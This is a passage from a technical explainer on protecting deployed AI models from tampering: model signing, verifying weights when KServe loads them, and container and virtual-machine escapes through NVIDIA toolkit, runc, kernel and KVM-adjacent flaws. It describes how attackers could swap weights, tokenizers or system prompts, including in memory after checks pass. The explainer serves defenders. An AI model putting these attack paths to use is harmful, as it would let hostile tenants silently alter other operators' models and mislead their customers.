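It also matters who signs. If Hugging Face had signed uploads itself, as in Kaggle's prototype, an intruder with enough control of the hub could have produced valid signatures for altered models. The public log would have recorded these signatures, and publishers who checked it could have found ones they never made. Control of the hub is not enough to forge a signature that IBM makes with its own login or key. CoSAI writes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious hub, but this is true only for recipients who know who should have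 signed a model and reject models without that signer's signature.

Publishers' signatures may become more common on Hugging Face. NVIDIA, which already signs its own catalogue, has moved to buy the company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone with a certain key or login signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. The makers of these models could still give each one a valid signature.

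A signature also doesn't prove that nobody poisoned the model during training. Maruseac says people can't tell from the weights whether a model is malicious and only find out when they run it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, suggests that publishers also use Sigstore to prove properties of their training data. If a dataset later turned out to be poisoned, users could find the models trained on it. Until somebody discovered the poison, though, the proof would look the same as one for clean data.

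A signature also doesn't prove that anyone made a sensible decision to release the model. The employee behind Grok's February edit would presumably have signed it in good faith. Sigstore's developers want training software to sign each model automatically when it saves the file, so a model could be signed without anyone having looked at it. CoSAI recommends a signature at the end of training and another at publication. The bank's server would have to require the publication signature, because every failed experiment would also have the signature from the end of training.

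## Checking a model as it is loaded in KServe

A signature protects the bank only if a program the bank runs checks it and refuses to start a model that fails. KServe, a widely used open-source platform for serving models, mostly downloads models without such a check. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) examined four routes by which a model can reach a KServe server and worked out where a check could go on each.

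KServe runs on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers across a cluster of machines called nodes. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod run on the same node and can share files. To serve a model, a company gives KServe a description of the service, including the model's address, and KServe creates the pod.

### What admission control can check

Kubernetes can check a pod's description before accepting it, much as Google's BAB checks a job. For production clusters, Kubernetes (2023) suggests automating this with tools such as Sigstore's policy-controller. If the bank wants to start its inference server, the pod's description names a container image in a registry, a server that stores images. The admission controller looks up the image's signature and rejects the pod unless the signer is on the bank's list.

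The description can name the image by tag or by digest. Anyone with write access to that part of the registry can move a tag, such as "v2", to a different image. With a digest, the node can check that the image it downloads is the one the controller approved, so a substitute won't start.

Admission control can also enforce rules unrelated to tampering. In a demonstration in Mikhalev's *AI-BOM at Admission* (2026), a cluster refused a signed model because of its licence. The Kubernetes project signs its own images, but *One Signed Answer* (Kubernetes, 2026) explains that the signature shows only that an image went through the official promotion process, not how it was built.

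Model weights are usually stored outside the container image because they are large, often come from a different team, and are retrained on a different schedule from server code updates. A KServe pod therefore usually starts with an init container, which has to finish before the main containers start. This container, the storage initializer, downloads the model into a shared folder. Admission control approves the pod before the download, when it can check only the model's address, and whoever controls the storage decides what is at that address.

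An attacker can break into the storage, point a version label on a model hub to other files, or intercept the download. In each case, the pod starts and serves the attacker's weights. The publisher's signature may be in the same folder, but no program reads it.

Spolti's *Announcing KServe v0.18* (2026) gives typical model addresses in its examples, which identify Llama models on Hugging Face by name, without a version or digest. A server would therefore load whatever the name currently points to. The same release notes report that KServe's developers had pinned the tools in their build process to exact digests to prevent supply-chain attacks.

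### Four ways to deliver a model

For each delivery path, Kliukovkin asks which component fetches the bytes and whether an admission check can link the approved reference to the bytes that arrive. When a model is a set of loose files in cloud storage or on a hub, the storage initializer fetches it and no admission check can make that link. Kliukovkin calls this delivery path the prevailing pattern, but he infers that from KServe's documentation and defaults rather than from a survey of users.

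A company can instead package the model as a container image. In KServe's older method, called a modelcar, the image runs as an extra container in the pod, and KServe creates a link through which the inference server reads the model files. The node's container software fetches the model like any other image, so admission control can verify it. The extra container must keep running as long as the model does. The pod's containers must also be able to see each other's processes, which weakens the isolation between them.

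Image volumes, stable since Kubernetes 1.36, avoid the extra container. The kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on each node, arranges the image's download, and Kubernetes attaches the contents to the inference server's container as a folder. Admission control can again verify the image reference. The folder is read-only, and programs in it can't be executed directly (Kubernetes, 2024). These restrictions don't neutralise a malicious pickle file, since Python runs the code in the file.

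Image volumes only help if the admission controller checks them. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design document for the feature, warned that existing admission checks would need to be updated because the image appears in a different part of the pod's description. Kliukovkin found that current tools still need custom configuration to check it there. A cluster could therefore have a strict signature policy for its programs and still let an unsigned model through.

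The reference should also contain a digest, but the example in Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* uses a tag and has each node download the image only if it has no copy yet. If someone moved the tag to a new model, nodes with the old model would keep serving it while a newly added node fetched the new one, and a customer's answer would depend on which node received the question. Red Hat promotes image volumes in OpenShift as a way for data scientists to push new models to the registry without changing the serving containers. An attacker who could write to the registry could replace a model the same way, unless the company pins digests.

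Kliukovkin also wrote a fourth path for clusters that can't use image volumes. The model is again an image in a registry, but the storage initializer downloads it. The model appears in the pod's description only as an argument to the initializer, so admission tools don't recognise it as an image. If a company switched a signed model from an image volume to this path, its cluster could stop verifying the model even though the model hadn't changed.

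Kliukovkin concludes that a platform should verify the reference at admission where it can, and otherwise put the check in the component that handles the bytes. For loose files and his fourth path, that component is the storage initializer.

### What the check costs

Companies start extra copies of a model when demand rises, and they would be tempted to turn off a check that slowed this down. Kliukovkin measured the delay on one Amazon virtual machine with 8 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. The machine ran a single-node cluster together with the registry and the file storage, so the downloads didn't cross a real network. Each test model was a tiny working model padded with random data to 2, 14 or 140 gigabytes, the size of models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The results are medians of ten runs, or five for the largest size.

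Downloading 140 gigabytes without a check took 2,220 seconds. Computing the digest during the download changed this by less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash each piece while waiting for the next. Computing it in a separate pass afterwards raised the total to 3,407 seconds, or 53.4% more. For 14 gigabytes, the separate pass added 7%, because the machine could read much of the file from memory instead of disk.

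Both percentages depend on the hardware. The disk could transfer about 131 megabytes per second, so reading 140 gigabytes takes at least 18 minutes, and the separate pass added about 20 minutes. A faster disk would shorten that pass. Hashing during the download added no time partly because the download was slow, at about 63 megabytes per second. Even the slowest processor result in Gan and Ghodsi's tests of Sentry works out at about 330 megabytes per second. On a network that delivers several gigabytes per second, a single stream of hashing would probably fall behind, and the company would have to hash pieces in parallel. Kliukovkin didn't measure how long verifying a signature takes, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

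He also measured how long a new pod took to give its first answer. In a first start, the node had no copy of the model image.

| Delivery | First start, 14 GB | Later start, 14 GB | First start, 140 GB | Later start, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 443 s | 11.4 s | 4,586 s | 11.7 s |
| Modelcar | 363 s | 15.2 s | 4,603 s | 15.8 s |
| Loose files in storage | 138 s | 128 s | 2,319 s | 2,442 s |

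Loose files have to be downloaded again at every start, which took about 40.7 minutes for the largest model. An image volume took 11.7 seconds once the node had a copy. The first start with an image volume took about twice as long as a plain download, because the container software writes the whole image to disk and then unpacks it. A company that starts a large model more than once on the same node would save time with image volumes, which are also easier to verify.

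A real language model would take longer than 11.7 seconds, since the test didn't include loading weights into a GPU. Results on many nodes could also differ, because the nodes would compete for the same registry. Kliukovkin has a stake in the results, since he wrote both KServe's support for image volumes and the proposal for checking loose files that the hashing test was meant to justify. He has published his test programs and raw data so others can repeat the measurements.

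### The proposed policy

The proposal, RFC 5789, would add the check to the storage initializer, where KServe can already decrypt models. A service's description could then include a pinned digest, a required signer, or both.

A pinned digest is the fingerprint that the downloaded model must match. Since a model is usually a folder, the pin covers the manifest of its files, as in the OpenSSF signature format. For the bank's refund assistant, the description would contain the number 30 from the earlier example, and the server would refuse any set of files that produced a different number.

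A required signer is a key or identity whose signature the bank accepts. CoSAI favours letting the recipient choose whom to trust because this makes it easier to respond to a compromise. If a supplier had signed false claims, the bank could remove that supplier from its list of required signers without waiting for anyone else to act.

In enforce mode, the pod starts only if the check succeeds. It does not start if the signature is missing, the source of trusted keys is unreachable or the checking program crashes. Otherwise, an attacker with write access to the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

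The same attacker can use enforce mode to cause an outage, because corrupting one file stops new copies of the model from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this trade-off. For the bank, an assistant that is unavailable for an afternoon does less harm than one that an attacker has altered to promise refunds.

The proposal also includes a warn mode, which starts the pod even if the check fails and reports the failure in the service's status, an event and a metric. This mode provides no protection, because the attacker's model may already be answering customers by the time an engineer reads the warning. Like the dry run in Google's product, it is a step towards enforcement, and Kliukovkin wants a time limit on it. Different teams could have different policies, but only someone with cluster-wide rights could grant an exception, so that a careless team couldn't switch off its own protection.

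### A rollback attack on the bank's model

Suppose the bank's supplier replaced the refund assistant in September because customers had found a way to make the June version promise refunds. The June version had the weights 3, 7 and 1, with the same settings and tokenizer as now. The toy digest of its weights is 3×1 + 7×2 + 1×3 = 20. The manifest gives 20×1 + 10×2 + 8×3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. The supplier signed 31 in June, and the signature was 4.

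An attacker with write access to the bank's storage copies the June files and their signature over the September ones. If the bank requires only the supplier's signature, the server cubes 4 and gets 64, which again leaves a remainder of 31. The digest of the files on its disk is also 31. The signature is genuine and the signer is on the list, so the flawed model starts. If the bank had pinned the digest, the server would compare 31 with the 30 in the description and refuse to start the model.

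The proposed signer rule can also require a particular model name and, if the signed statement includes one, a version. Requiring the September version would stop the attack, while requiring only the name would just stop the attacker from substituting a different model by the same supplier. RFC 5789 does not specify how a server should judge whether a signature is recent enough.

Pinning a digest avoids that problem, but someone has to edit the description for every update. Anyone who can edit the pin can choose the model, so each edit needs the same two-person review as a change to a production prompt. RFC 5789 assumes that the description is trustworthy and offers no protection against an attacker who can rewrite it.

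### A change between the check and the load

Suppose the September files arrive intact. At 9:00 the storage initializer computes 30, which matches the pin, and exits. The inference server then starts reading the files from the shared folder, which would take about 18 minutes for 140 gigabytes on Kliukovkin's disk. At 9:05 another container in the pod, perhaps a logging tool with a compromised library, makes the tokenizer swap from the earlier example. The server reads the altered tokenizer at 9:10 and uses it, although the check succeeded.

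The inference server can only read the folder, but another container in the pod, or an engineer with permission to run commands inside the pod, may be able to write to it. The proposal assumes that all the containers in the pod are trustworthy and relies on the cluster's rules to ensure this.

The gap between checking the files and using them lasts much longer than the 18 minutes of loading. If the inference server crashes in the afternoon and restarts within the same pod, Kubernetes doesn't run the storage initializer again, so the server reloads files that nobody has checked since 9:00. An image volume is safer because it is read-only for every container that uses it, although an attacker who controlled the node could still change the files.

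Checking loose model files at admission would widen the gap between checking the model and loading it. An admission tool could look up the model's address, verify the signature of the files there, and approve the pod. But the storage initializer downloads the model later, when the address may point to different files.

### What companies can use now

RFC 5789 was under review and not merged in July 2026, and it is unclear whether KServe has adopted it since. KServe's documentation of the storage initializer covers logins and custom certificates but not checks of digests or signatures. KServe has merged support for image volumes, so a company with a recent version of Kubernetes can package its models as images, pin their digests and extend its admission rules to cover them.

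Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator for models that are kept as loose files. An operator is a program that automates a task in a Kubernetes cluster. When someone creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds an init container that checks the model's signature and signer. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start.

The Sigstore program works with any software that reads a model from an attached volume, but Kliukovkin points out that it doesn't recognize KServe's download addresses and can't pin a digest. The June version of the refund assistant might therefore pass the check. Sigstore's main example partly solves this by requiring the signer to be an automated GitHub job whose identity includes a version tag, so a model signed under an older tag would fail. If the signer is a person identified by an email address, as in Sigstore's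 other example, an older model would pass.

A pod without the label starts unchecked. Red Hat, which distributes the program, therefore overstates the protection when it writes in its catalogue that "only models with proven authenticity and integrity are admitted into the cluster". To make that true, a company would need a separate admission rule that rejects unlabelled model servers. Sigstore described the program as an early alpha version and planned to connect it to its policy-controller so that models could be verified at admission.

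The program can also repeat its check at set intervals, according to its README, *model validation operator*. If a later check fails, the program logs the error and reports that the pod is not ready, but leaves the containers running. Kubernetes normally stops sending requests to a pod in that state. The next check would catch the tokenizer swap, but some customers would already have received wrong answers. The check reads the files on the volume, so it can't detect a change to weights already loaded into memory.

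## How a container was escaped through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

The checks described so far run on a machine that the attacker doesn't control. But a cloud provider may run several customers' models on one host, and a hostile customer who takes over that host can change the other models after they have passed every check. Containers are supposed to prevent such a takeover. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published a way to escape a container through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs.

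### How Linux makes a container

Container software creates a container by applying several restrictions to an ordinary process, because Linux has no single setting that does this. Some restrictions limit system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel, such as to open a file or send data. Others limit root, the administrator account that can normally do anything on a Linux machine.

| Mechanism | What it does | Effect on tampering |
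|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Give the process its own view of files, other processes and the network | Hide other tenants' models |
| Control groups | Cap processor time and memory, and can restrict devices | Mostly limit resources |
| Dropped privileges | Remove most of root's powers, even from root inside the container | Block ways around the namespaces |
| System-call filter | Refuses system calls the program shouldn't need | Puts some flawed kernel code out of reach |
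| Layered image | Lets containers share unchanging layers, with a private layer for each one's changes | Keeps one container's changes out of the others |
| Read-only root file system | Stops the process from changing its own image's files | Protects weights stored in the image |

Namespaces are the main protection against a hostile tenant. The bank's weights may be on the same disk as his files, but namespaces give his process a directory tree that doesn't contain them. Dropped privileges keep him from attaching the whole disk to his container and finding them there. Control groups, which stop him from using up the memory that the bank's assistant needs, matter least because changing a weight takes hardly any memory.

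A read-only root file system limits what an attacker can do after breaking into the bank's own inference server. The attacker can't overwrite weights in the image, but can still change the weights in memory and any files in a writable folder attached to the container.

The host's kernel enforces all these restrictions, but they don't apply to programs that run on the host as root. An attacker who takes over such a program is therefore free of them all.

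### Why a GPU container needs a helper on the host

A containerised program can't use a GPU without help. Part of NVIDIA's driver runs in the host's kernel, and the rest is a set of libraries that must match it. Whoever builds an image can't know which driver version the host will have, so something has to add the right libraries and give the container access to the GPU when it starts. If the container did this itself, it would need the privileges on the host that isolation takes away.

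NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives a container access to the GPU from outside the container. When a customer starts a container with Docker, Docker passes the request to containerd, which manages the containers on a machine. A smaller program, runc, then sets up the namespaces and control groups. The toolkit adds hooks to this sequence, which are helper programs that run at fixed points during start-up. Wiz points out that key restrictions are not yet in force when the hooks run. They work with the host's privileges on a file system whose contents the customer chose.

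### The flaw of July 2025

An environment variable is a named setting that a program receives when it starts. An image can define such variables for its own programs, for example to choose a language. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, one type of hook also inherits the image's variables unless configured not to, and NVIDIA had not configured it that way. Some variables influence which code a Linux program loads, so a hostile image could make NVIDIA's helper run the image's code as root on the host.

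An attacker could exploit the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, without corrupting memory or guessing anything. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a failure to restrict environment variables before the hook starts. Wiz needed only a three-line image definition and a small program to exploit it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that Wiz's researchers had shown the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin that May and won $30,000. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10 and lists data tampering among its possible effects.

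NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and in version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Anyone who couldn't upgrade immediately could turn off the hook, but would lose the feature that lets a container bring a newer version of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for calculations on GPUs) than the host's driver was made for.

Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to the security news site The Hacker News. That figure reflects how common the toolkit was; to exploit the flaw, an attacker also needed a way to get their container image onto the host. The danger was greatest at services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs.

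### An earlier flaw and its incomplete repair

In September 2024 Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, an earlier vulnerability involving the same CUDA feature. The toolkit looked up certain library files in the image and attached them to the container a moment later. In the gap between check and use, a hostile image could change what the file names referred to, so that the toolkit attached the host's entire file system instead.

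This let the container read the host's files but not change them. The files included the connection points through which the host's container software receives commands. These still accepted commands, so the attacker could use one to start a new container with full privileges and gain control of the host.

Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, reported a way to bypass NVIDIA's first patch, and Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also found the patch incomplete. The next patch turned off the risky step by default. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), the toolkit no longer mounts the image's compatibility libraries in the container's default library folder.

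NVIDIA fixed another time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability in July 2026. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, an attacker could use it to run code, gain privileges and tamper with data.

| Flaw | Disclosed | Severity | Last affected toolkit version | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
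| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

The individual mistakes were fixable, but more flaws of this kind are likely because the toolkit still has to handle untrusted files with the host's privileges.

### What control of the host means for another tenant's model

Suppose the attacker rents GPU time from the provider that runs the bank's refund assistant, and his container runs on the same host as the assistant's. He escapes from his container and becomes root on the host.

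He can reach every container's files from the host, so he could start by swapping two entries in the bank's tokenizer, as in the earlier example. The change takes effect when the inference server next loads the model. A signature check at that point would detect it, unless he has also altered the checking program, which runs on the same host.

Tampering with the running process is harder to detect because the files on disk stay intact and their signatures remain valid. Wiz's researchers found that controlling the host let them debug active processes, and a debugger can pause a program and change its code or data. An attacker could use one to delete "do not" from the system prompt after it reaches the inference server, or to rewrite finished answers.

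He could also change the weights in memory, because root can write to any process's main memory. Once the weights are on the GPU, the host's driver manages access to them, and he controls the driver. If he changed the toy model's 7 to a 5 there, the bank would serve the altered model until the next reload. A system like Sentry, which hashes weights on the GPU, could in principle detect the change, but the program that starts Sentry and passes on its result would also be running on the machine he controls.

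The damage can spread beyond one host. *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, warns that an escaped attacker may gain access to the kubelet and, through it, to every other pod on the node. Wiz found several cloud providers exposed to the 2024 flaw, and at some of them an attacker could take over a whole cluster shared by several tenants. The July 2026 intruder at Hugging Face took a similar path. Quartz (2026) reports that the intruder went from a data-processing pipeline to control of a node, and then into several internal clusters. Hugging Face tightened admission control on its clusters afterwards.

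### Where image signing helps

If a provider lets customers bring their own images, signing does not stop this attack. A hostile customer can sign his image with his own key, and admission control will confirm that the image is his and unchanged, then allow it to start. The provider could insist on building every image itself, but many customers pay to run their own software.

Signing is much more useful on a cluster that the bank runs for itself, where the images come from its own build service and a few suppliers, and an admission policy can refuse all others. According to Wiz, an attacker could get a malicious image into such a company by tricking an employee into running it or by gaining access to the image repository. A signature policy stops both attacks, as long as neither the employee nor the attacker can sign as an approved publisher.

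The node also has to run the image that admission control approved. Karp (2026), in *Patch releases addressing CVE-2026-50195*, describes a containerd flaw that let someone allowed to create pods make a node store their image under another image's tag. Other pods on the node would then run that image instead of the approved one if they used the tag and accepted a local copy. Naming images by digest should prevent this substitution too.

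Even a perfect image policy does not protect against an attacker who breaks into the bank's signed inference server through a bug. The attacker is then inside a container with a valid signature and can attack the kernel from there.

### Later flaws in container software and the kernel

In November 2025 the developers of runc fixed three flaws that allowed full container escapes. The kernel presents some of its controls as files, and runc is supposed to keep containers from writing to the dangerous ones. A hostile image could defeat this protection by redirecting runc's own operations. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, notes that the attacks can't affect anyone who doesn't run untrusted images. He gives each flaw a severity of 7.3 but expects the rating would be much higher from the perspective of Docker or Kubernetes. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 contain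 the fixes.

Another containerd flaw, from June 2026, closely resembled NVIDIA's. Containerd passed on an image's labels, which are short descriptive notes, without checking them. If another program acted on a label, a hostile image could run a command on the host. Karp credits several independent finders, including Anthropic researchers working with Claude and a Google team using Gemini.

Flaws in the kernel are worse, because they don't depend on a hostile image. The most relevant to AI models is Copy Fail, which researchers disclosed in April 2026. The kernel keeps recently read files in main memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. Copy Fail let an ordinary process change the cached copy of any file it could read. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) gives the size of each change as four bytes, enough to overwrite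 two model weights in the common 16-bit format.

All containers on a host share one page cache. In *copy.fail*, obormot explains that if two containers use the same image layer, each file in it is in memory only once. If two tenants ran the same public model from the same layer, one could have altered the weights that the other's server loaded next, even though the layer was read-only and the copy on disk still matched its signature. A check made before the change would have missed it, and the evidence would have disappeared when the kernel dropped the cached copy.

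Docker (2026) tried to block Copy Fail with a system-call filter, because many Linux distributions had no repaired kernel yet. The filter could detect the dangerous request in its usual form, but an older system call keeps the details of the request in the program's memory, which a filter can't read. Docker therefore blocked that call entirely, which cut off networking for many older 32-bit programs. Docker's next version restored the call and instead used AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that check an operation inside the kernel, however the program requested it. Hosts without either system remained partly exposed until they got a new kernel.

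The Linux flaw CVE-2026-80521 was in code that lets processes on one machine communicate. Containers need this communication so often that the default system-call filters allow it. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that an attack could bypass namespaces, control groups and system-call filters. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw on 6 August 2026, but Ubuntu still hadn't shipped the fix on 23 September, when anyone could already download a working attack. The security company DepthFirst found the flaw with an AI model, and argues that AI has made such discoveries so easy that nobody should treat containers as a security boundary any more.

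### User namespaces and gVisor

A user namespace gives a container its own list of user accounts, so root inside the container is an unprivileged user outside it. Sarai recommends user namespaces as protection against two of the three runc flaws, because such a user can't write to the kernel's control files. Running the program as a non-root user has a similar effect, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026) describes a containerd flaw that let a crafted image run as root despite a rule against it.

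User namespaces work with GPUs, since NVIDIA's toolkit also supports container software that runs without root. They add little overhead, but they may expose more of the kernel to attack. iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* cites an estimate from Edera that they increase the exposed part by more than 200%. Edera sells an alternative, so the estimate may be biased, but the concern is reasonable because an attacker who exploits the kernel usually ends up as root on the host, however few privileges his process started with.

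Google's gVisor protects the kernel more directly by handling most of a container's system calls itself, so that they never reach the host's kernel. It would probably have stopped Copy Fail and the September flaw, because the container couldn't have reached the faulty code. This slows down programs that make many system calls. A model server should slow down less while it is calculating, since most of that work happens on the GPU.

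However, GPU support weakens gVisor's protection. gVisor has to forward GPU commands to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so code in the container can still reach flaws in the driver. It supports only certain driver versions and also relies on NVIDIA's toolkit to set up the container. Wiz confirmed that the 2024 toolkit flaw could attach the host's files to a gVisor container too, although the last step, taking control of the host, needed changes on some Linux distributions.

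Wiz and DepthFirst both recommend virtual machines as the stronger boundary. If each tenant's containers ran inside a separate virtual machine, an escape through the toolkit would give the attacker only the kernel of his own virtual machine. But he may then escape the virtual machine too. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced on 6 December that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to breach containers and install malware, and had also compromised a hypervisor. The company hasn't disclosed which flaws they used.

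## How a virtual machine was escaped through the Linux kernel

In August 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and runs code for its customers, offered up to a million dollars in total for flaws that let an attacker escape from its virtual machines (Vercel, 2026). A researcher found one within three days.

### How a processor keeps guests apart

A guest's kernel is written to control a whole computer. Modern processors have a mode that runs the guest's code directly on the chip at almost full speed. When the guest tries an operation reserved for the hypervisor, the processor interrupts it and hands control to the hypervisor. On Linux hosts, the hypervisor usually has two parts: KVM, which is part of the host's kernel and manages the guest's use of the processor and memory, and an ordinary program that sets up the virtual machine and simulates its devices.

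The processor divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. The hypervisor keeps a table for each guest that translates the guest's page numbers into physical ones. The bank's table might translate page 5 to physical page 812, while the attacker's translates page 5 to physical page 340. If the bank's weights are in physical page 812, the attacker can't change them, because no entry in his table points there. He can become root in his guest and rewrite every table its kernel keeps, but the processor still applies the hypervisor's table afterwards.

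A guest also needs a disk and a network connection. The hypervisor usually simulates these with virtio, a family of simplified devices designed for virtual machines. To send a packet, the guest writes it into memory shared with the host and then notifies the host. The host typically passes the packet on through its own networking code. The guest's disk is often a file on the host, so the host's storage code handles every read and write.

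Some devices are too complicated to simulate, so the host gives the guest a real one. GPUs and network cards can read and write main memory without going through the processor's tables. Without a further check, an attacker could order his GPU to overwrite memory outside his virtual machine. The IOMMU, a unit between the devices and main memory, prevents this by translating every address a device uses through a table that the host controls. The table for the attacker's GPU contains only the attacker's pages. The IOMMU doesn't protect the GPU's own memory, so tenants who share one GPU need some other barrier between their weights.

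### What guests and containers share with the host

A program in a container can make hundreds of different system calls to the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles those calls, and the guest can reach the host only through the hypervisor and the virtual devices.

This difference mattered for Copy Fail, the flaw that let one container alter another's cached files. E2B, which sells sandboxes built on small virtual machines, explains that its customers were safe from each other because every sandbox has its own kernel and page cache. A tenant could have used Copy Fail only against his own sandbox. In June, AlmaLinux (2026), a Linux distribution, warned of another such flaw, a mistake in the code for fragmented network packets that let an unprivileged user in a container become root on the host. In a virtual machine, the same attack should have given that user control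 of only the guest's kernel.

It is hard to quantify how much safer this is. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on six properties, including how much of the host a guest can reach, how many flaws are publicly known and how quickly patches arrive. They concluded that no single property is enough to judge a product.

### Firecracker, Kata Containers and GPUs

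A full virtual machine simulates many devices that a cloud program never uses, and each one adds code that an attacker can probe. Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon's cloud business AWS, simulates only a few. Its virtual machines, called microVMs, start quickly enough that a provider can create one for each task.

Even this small program has had a serious flaw. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an April security bulletin, describes a mistake in a virtual device that might have let a guest's root user crash Firecracker or, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, run code on the host. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, recommends upgrading to version 1.14.4 or 1.15.1.

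Kata Containers, another open-source project, lets Kubernetes start each pod in its own small virtual machine. The bank could keep its container images and most of its admission rules. Kata wouldn't prevent the tokenizer swap in the earlier example, though, because the compromised logging tool and the inference server were in the same pod and would share a virtual machine.

A model server usually also needs a GPU. The host can give a guest the whole card, which is called passthrough. NVIDIA's driver then runs inside the guest, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it gains control only of the guest's kernel, which he could already control. He might still try to alter the card's firmware and leave the change for the next tenant, so the provider has to reset and check the card between tenants. Amazon designed Firecracker without GPU passthrough, and Kata pods with GPUs usually use a larger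 hypervisor program such as QEMU.

Whole cards are expensive, so providers also divide them. Some of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can be split into up to seven slices, each with its own processing units and memory. Alternatively, several guests can take turns on the same processing units while each keeps a fixed share of the memory. Both methods need NVIDIA's management software on the host when the slices go to virtual machines, and a flaw in that software could expose the host or another tenant's weights. Passthrough is safer for a model worth protecting, and large models tend to need several whole cards anyway.

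### The escape from Vercel's sandbox

Vercel Sandbox runs unvetted code, such as programs that AI agents write. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM on a physical server that Vercel rents from Amazon. The customer's code runs in a container inside the microVM, but Vercel doesn't treat that container as a security boundary. It assumes that hostile code already controls the microVM's kernel, and it excluded container escapes that stayed inside the microVM.

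The contest ran from 18 August to 1 September and paid up to $50,000 per report. Shortly before it began, Vercel's chief technology officer directed an open-weight AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel and wrote a fuzzer, but it didn't escape.

Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, explains in *PwnEscape* that he looked beyond the hypervisor because a guest also interacts with the host's networking, packet filters and memory management. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the source code analysis, while people directed the work and tested the findings.

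A guest can leave the host to finish a packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), the host's kernel trusted the guest's information about where to write the result, so a hostile guest could make the kernel overwrite part of a packet that the kernel had already checked.

On Vercel's live service, Yibelo showed that a guest could read some of the host's memory, but he did not show a full escape. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Vercel confirmed that each packet could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory back to the guest, for as long as the guest kept sending packets. Yibelo crashed a host and gained root access to one only in tests on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in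 the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

The leak alone would not let anyone alter a model. But 32 bytes is the length of a common type of encryption key, and an attacker who found a key or password in the leaked memory might use it to change files elsewhere. Root access on the host is far worse because it gives the attacker control of every guest.

Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the finding on 3 October and called it a "KVM 0day". AlmaLinux points out that the fault is in the host's networking code, not in KVM. Other hypervisors can send their guests' packets through the same code, and Yibelo reports that his escape also worked with many of them. The October case disproved an earlier claim in *Dirty Frag*, a forum post about a different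 kernel flaw, that an attacker would need a bug in Firecracker or KVM to escape from a microVM.

### The fix

The kernel's maintainers published the flaw on 15 October as CVE-2026-99999 and rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to their record, reprinted in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), others have independently reproduced the flaw. The fix makes the kernel check the guest's information before completing a checksum. The maintainers would prefer to reject such packets on arrival, but that more thorough check "needs more work".

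OpenNET's *PwnEscape* (2026) lists fixed releases for seven kernel series, from 5.10.272 to 7.2.11. Distributions often add fixes to older kernels under their own version numbers, so an administrator should also check the distribution's notice. The faulty code dates from 2008 and 2010, before Firecracker existed, and was in every kernel AlmaLinux had released.

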